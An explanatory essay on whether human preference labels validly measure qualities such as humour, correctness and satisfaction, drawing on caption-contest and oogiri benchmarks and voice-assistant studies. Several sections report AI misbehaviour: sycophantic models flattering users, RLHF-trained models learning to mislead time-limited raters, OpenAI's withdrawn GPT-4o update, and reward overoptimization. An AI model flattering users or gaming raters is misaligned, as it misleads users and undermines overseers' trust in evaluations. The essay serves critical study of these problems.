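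A score in the mid-60s on the editors' pairs is therefore no evidence that a model understands humour, if understanding means seeing why a caption suits its picture. The matching task is a much better test of that, because all five options are finalists from some contest, and Hessel and colleagues balanced the wrong options so that a model couldn't do better than chance by reading only the captions.

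The ranking labels do reflect humour to some extent. Phrasing is part of a joke, so a model that has learned to recognise a crisp punchline has learned something about what makes people laugh. It may also have learned the magazine's house style. Hessel and colleagues used a text-only filter to discard entries that were easy to recognise as poor, so the remaining clues in the text are probably subtler. Earlier studies that they summarise found that predictability of wording, ease of reading and the presence of names all helped to identify the funnier caption.

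The result also doesn't show how stronger models get their scores. GPT-4, given a description of each cartoon, reached 73.3% on the crowd's pairs, 14 points above T5-11B, which was given only the captions. Some of that lead may come from understanding the cartoons, and some from judging sentences better. Running GPT-4 on the captions alone would separate the two. Every new model evaluated on a caption test should also be run this way, because an old model's baseline underestimates how well a new one can score from wording alone.

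The three people matched captions to cartoons almost perfectly, so they evidently understood the jokes, but they predicted the editors' choices no better than a model that had seen no cartoons. Equal scores on the editors' pairs therefore don't imply equal abilities, since understanding a joke isn't enough to predict an editor's choice and, on this evidence, isn't necessary for doing moderately well.

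*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer models in Cards Against Humanity, a party game where players complete a sentence with the funniest of ten cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 rounds that people had played online. They chose the same card as the player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Choosing the card that was most popular overall, regardless of the sentence, matched the player 19.1% of the time. This baseline had the advantage of information about players' tastes that the models lacked. Each label was also one person's choice, so even a perfect judge of average taste might have scored low. But someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the baseline was the best judge of humour, even though it ignored the sentence.

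### Moving a joke to the wrong prompt

Hiding the cartoon may make so little difference because both captions in a pair were written for it. If both fit the picture, fit does little to distinguish them, and the preference between them depends more on wording. To test whether people's ratings depend on fit, researchers have to include captions that don't fit.

In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this for oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a funny line. For the prompt "A taxi driver who has awakened", one answer was "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?" The researchers took 200 prompts from two websites where users vote on the answers. Four people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on funniness and five other qualities, including "empathy", meaning how relatable the answer is.

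| Answer | Novelty | Clarity | Relevance | Empathy | Funniness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes on the website | 2.63 | 3.03 | 3.05 | 2.62 | 2.56 |
| Average votes | 2.32 | 2.57 | 2.65 | 2.10 | 1.91 |
| Fewest votes | 2.14 | 2.02 | 2.26 | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Most votes, but for another prompt | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Deliberately serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 1.37 | 2.84 | 3.06 | 2.02 | 0.98 |

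The first three rows are good evidence that the measures agree. On one of the two websites, voters can see how many votes an answer already has, which could make popular answers more popular. But the new raters came from a separate site for paid work and, on average, put the three groups in the same order, so the votes must reflect something besides voters following one another.

The fourth row pairs answers from the same pool of winners with the wrong prompts, like a caption under the wrong cartoon. Their average funniness fell from 2.56 to 0.68, below even the least popular answers, while their novelty hardly changed. So raters respond strongly to the link between a joke and its prompt. But that link isn't enough to make an answer funny, since the serious answers were as relevant as the winners and weren't funny.

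Empathy had the strongest correlation with funniness in people's ratings, whereas novelty had the strongest in the ratings of the three language models that Sakabe and colleagues tested as judges. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem about what causes laughter, because the same person gave all six scores and someone who enjoyed an answer may have marked it up on everything. Having one group rate empathy and another rate funniness would be safer.

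The models rated the winning answers almost as funny under the wrong prompt as under the right one. GPT-4.1's average funniness rating fell from 2.64 to 2.41, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 3.36 to 3.29. A benchmark consisting only of pairs in which both jokes fit would not expose this weakness, though adding some misplaced jokes would be easy.

In Oogiri, readers who click "funny" each weigh novelty, clarity and other qualities in their own way. That works for a benchmark of overall funniness, but one that claims to measure creativity needs separate ratings of these qualities, because an answer can be highly original and still, like the misplaced winners, fail to amuse people.

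### One magazine's readers in one particular week

Hessel and colleagues call the *New Yorker* caption contest a narrow slice of humour, with its own language, region, culture and conventions. Its labels cover captions for the magazine's cartoons reasonably well, but not slapstick, stand-up or everyday jokes, so "humour" is too broad a name for a benchmark built on them. A higher score might reflect a better sense of humour or more familiarity with the magazine. One could tell which by testing whether models that improve on captions also improve on oogiri or stand-up routines. If fine-tuning on the contest raised only the caption score, the model would have learned the magazine's conventions rather than humour in general.

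Topicality is harder to assess. Readers rate captions soon after people write them, and a line about that month's scandal may puzzle readers a few years later. Some indirect evidence suggests this is a minor problem. Hessel and colleagues checked whether two models were less accurate on older contests in the matching task, which spans 14 years of cartoons. The correlation between contest date and accuracy was at most 0.08, with newer contests very slightly easier. If many finalists depended on forgotten news, one might expect a clearer trend. But the models' training data could have included the old news, and understanding a reference is different from still finding it funny. Asking today's readers to rate pairs from ten years ago would answer the question directly.

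Researchers have hardly tested whether the caption labels predict behavior. Economists can sometimes compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay. The equivalent for captions would be to compare ratings with whether people laugh aloud or send the cartoon to a friend. If the ratings failed to predict such behavior, researchers would still need to find out why. *Position* (2025), a paper on measuring generative AI, explains that a failed prediction can mean that researchers defined the construct badly, measured it badly, or both.

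### Answers that please and answers that are right

A mismatch between the label and the quality it names matters more when people's preferences stand in for something like correctness, because a voter can easily be wrong about whether an answer is true, whereas a reader can't be wrong about having laughed. Several experiments have examined what sways these votes.

A confident tone can influence how raters judge an answer's accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. Compared with more careful checking, the workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the less assertive ones. Tone influenced them even though they were asked about accuracy rather than which answer they preferred.

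Raters can also favor sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed people a false belief with two replies, one that corrected it and one that endorsed it persuasively. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot, which is when users most need help.

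Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training models on such judgements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the study, people had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of their wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

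Suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong, both before and after training. If raters accept an extra 24% of the wrong answers as right, the model's approval rate on a benchmark rises by 12 points, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Without the time limit, raters would have caught more of the errors, but few voters on a chatbot leaderboard spend even three minutes on an answer.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who got the flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A leaderboard based on these ratings would have put the flattering chatbot first. That ranking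 would be accurate if it were presented as a measure of which chatbot people liked, but the ratings are a poor guide to which one gave better advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

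OpenAI's fullest account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model was already trained on rewards from several sources, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

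The checks before release mostly measured the same thing as the new reward. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

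The company's thumbs ratings and user trial agreed, but this was weak evidence of quality because they shared a flaw, as the cost-based measures of medical need did. Both recorded whether people liked an answer at the time. The testers' unease conflicted with these results and was the only evidence from a different kind of measurement, but it was the easiest to dismiss because it came without numbers.

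OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of earlier conversations, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Still, the case shows that a model can get good user ratings while behaving in ways its developer considers harmful. OpenAI has since said it will hold back a model over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

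### Test scores and user satisfaction

Some researchers question ordinary benchmarks instead of preference ratings, and ask whether scores based on an answer key predict what users like.

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) scored 18 models that people talk to aloud on 40 tasks from existing benchmarks. They then had 776 people each hold a ten-minute conversation with one of seven of these models and rate their satisfaction with it from 1 to 6. Across the seven models, the correlation between benchmark score and satisfaction was 0.85.

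The high correlation between benchmark scores and average satisfaction comes from only seven models, and its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Much of it also depends on one weak model, Ultravox, which came last on both measures. Without Ultravox, the correlation is about 0.72. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-audio both scored 0.575 on the benchmarks, but their average satisfaction ratings were 4.2 and 5.0. A smaller OpenAI model with separate speech software scored only 0.498, yet people liked it better than Qwen3-Omni. The benchmarks can distinguish a poor voice assistant from a good one but are much less useful for choosing between two decent ones.

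The users' comments suggest a reason. Among dissatisfied users, 43% complained of robotic speech, 19% of stilted conversation and 17% of long-windedness, compared with 9% who complained that the assistant had misheard them. The benchmarks mostly tested whether answers were correct, so as measures of satisfaction they left out much of what bothered these users. But satisfaction correlated more strongly with people's ratings of an answer's quality (0.77) than with how natural the conversation felt (0.63), so users also cared about the content of the answers.

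Gan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict satisfaction from 100 selected benchmark questions, and report a correlation of 0.98. They warn that this figure is inflated. They left out one model at a time but calculated the correlation over all seven, including the six used for fitting.

*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) covers over 4,000 models but uses programs trained to imitate human preferences in place of human raters. For the largest models, a plain average over five benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the helpfulness ranking from one such program. Giving some questions more weight than others, with weights found using smaller models, raised the correlation to 0.71. With a second program that was also meant to judge helpfulness, it rose from 0.04 to 0.33. Benchmarks may therefore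 contain more information about preferences than their averages show, but how much depends on whose preferences, or which imitation of them, one tries to predict.

We can't tell from any of this which measure is right when they disagree. A voice assistant that answers correctly in a robotic voice is adequate for someone who wants a train time but worse for someone who wants company.

### What optimisation does to a label

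A label that was valid when researchers tested it can stop being valid once people start to compete for it. Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose an item's label L is its true quality Q plus an independent error E, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. If we know only the label, the best estimate of the quality is

E[Q | L] = L × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)).

If quality and error vary equally, half of a high label is error on average. Suppose Q and E each have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-labelled of 100 answers will have an average label of about 3.5 but an average quality of only about 1.8. The same effect inflates the score of a contest's top caption. With Q and E like these, the highest-labelled of 1,000 answers would still be better on average than the highest-labelled of 100, but by less than the labels suggest.

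A label does real damage only when it can be raised at the expense of quality. Suppose that agreeing with a user's mistake lowers an answer's correctness by one point and raises its pleasantness by two, and that users' ratings reflect the sum. Agreeing then raises the rating by one point even though the answer is less correct. Ratings may still track correctness very well in a collection of ordinary answers, which seldom flatter anyone, and a researcher who checked them there would call them valid. But a model trained to maximise the ratings will learn to agree with users' mistakes, and for those answers the ratings aren't valid.

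Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One large program played the part of human judgement, and smaller programs learned to imitate it from examples. The researchers then chose or trained answers to score well with an imitation, and watched what the original program thought of them. Its verdict improved at first and then got worse, while the imitation's score kept rising. When they picked the best of many answers, the original's score followed the curve

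R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from where they started, and α and β are constants. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and falls from there. Imitations that were larger or had learned from more data could withstand more optimisation. The experiment had no people in it, so it gives the shape of the problem and not the point at which a human label would fail.

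Jacobs and Wallach describe how American schools used students' test results to rate teachers, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. Bean and colleagues see a similar process in AI research. When many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it, even if no model has seen the questions.

The same thing could happen with the caption contest. A model that isn't shown the cartoon can match 59% to 65% of the labels, so a program trained to imitate those labels will probably reward good wording under any picture. A caption-writing model trained to score well with that program could learn to produce polished lines that sound like *New Yorker* captions but have little to do with the cartoon. Its training score would keep rising even though the crowd would presumably rate those captions badly, as the oogiri raters did the misplaced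 jokes.

Evidence that a label is valid therefore applies to the items on which it was gathered, and optimisation changes the items being rated. A team that trains against a label needs to check it again on the trained model's answers, using a slower or different kind of judgement that played no part in the training. Specialists could check a few hundred factual answers against sources, for example, while asking new readers could be enough for captions.

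### When preference is the construct

A defender of crowd ratings can reply that much of this is irrelevant to jokes. If "funny" means that people laugh, readers' preferences are the target rather than a proxy for it. If readers enjoy a topical reference that nobody will follow in five years, the caption was still funny that week. The success of the model that never saw a cartoon then shows something about what readers and editors like, rather than a flaw in the labels.

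The reply is right on its own terms, and it applies to more than jokes. The study of voice assistants treated user satisfaction as the standard and tests with answer keys as a proxy for it. Someone who objects that users shouldn't mind a robotic voice has misunderstood what the study was measuring.

However, the reply defends only the claim that certain people preferred certain items. It doesn't justify reporting the score as a measure of understanding humour, because a model can predict preferences without understanding. It also doesn't show that the labels apply to other audiences or to kinds of captions the readers never rated.

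Preferences also change over time, so a label can measure the wrong preference. OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up on Monday may regret the advice by Friday, and only a question asked on Friday would record that. Even if a developer accepts satisfaction as the construct, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can still be a poor measure of it.

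How widely the reply applies depends largely on whether people would change their minds if they knew more. A reader who laughed at a caption still found it funny even after learning that the editors rejected it, but a patient who preferred a confident answer about a drug dose stops preferring it after learning that the dose was wrong. Most requests to a chatbot fall between these cases. Someone who asks for a wedding speech wants guests to enjoy it, which is a matter of taste, but also wants the names and dates to be right.
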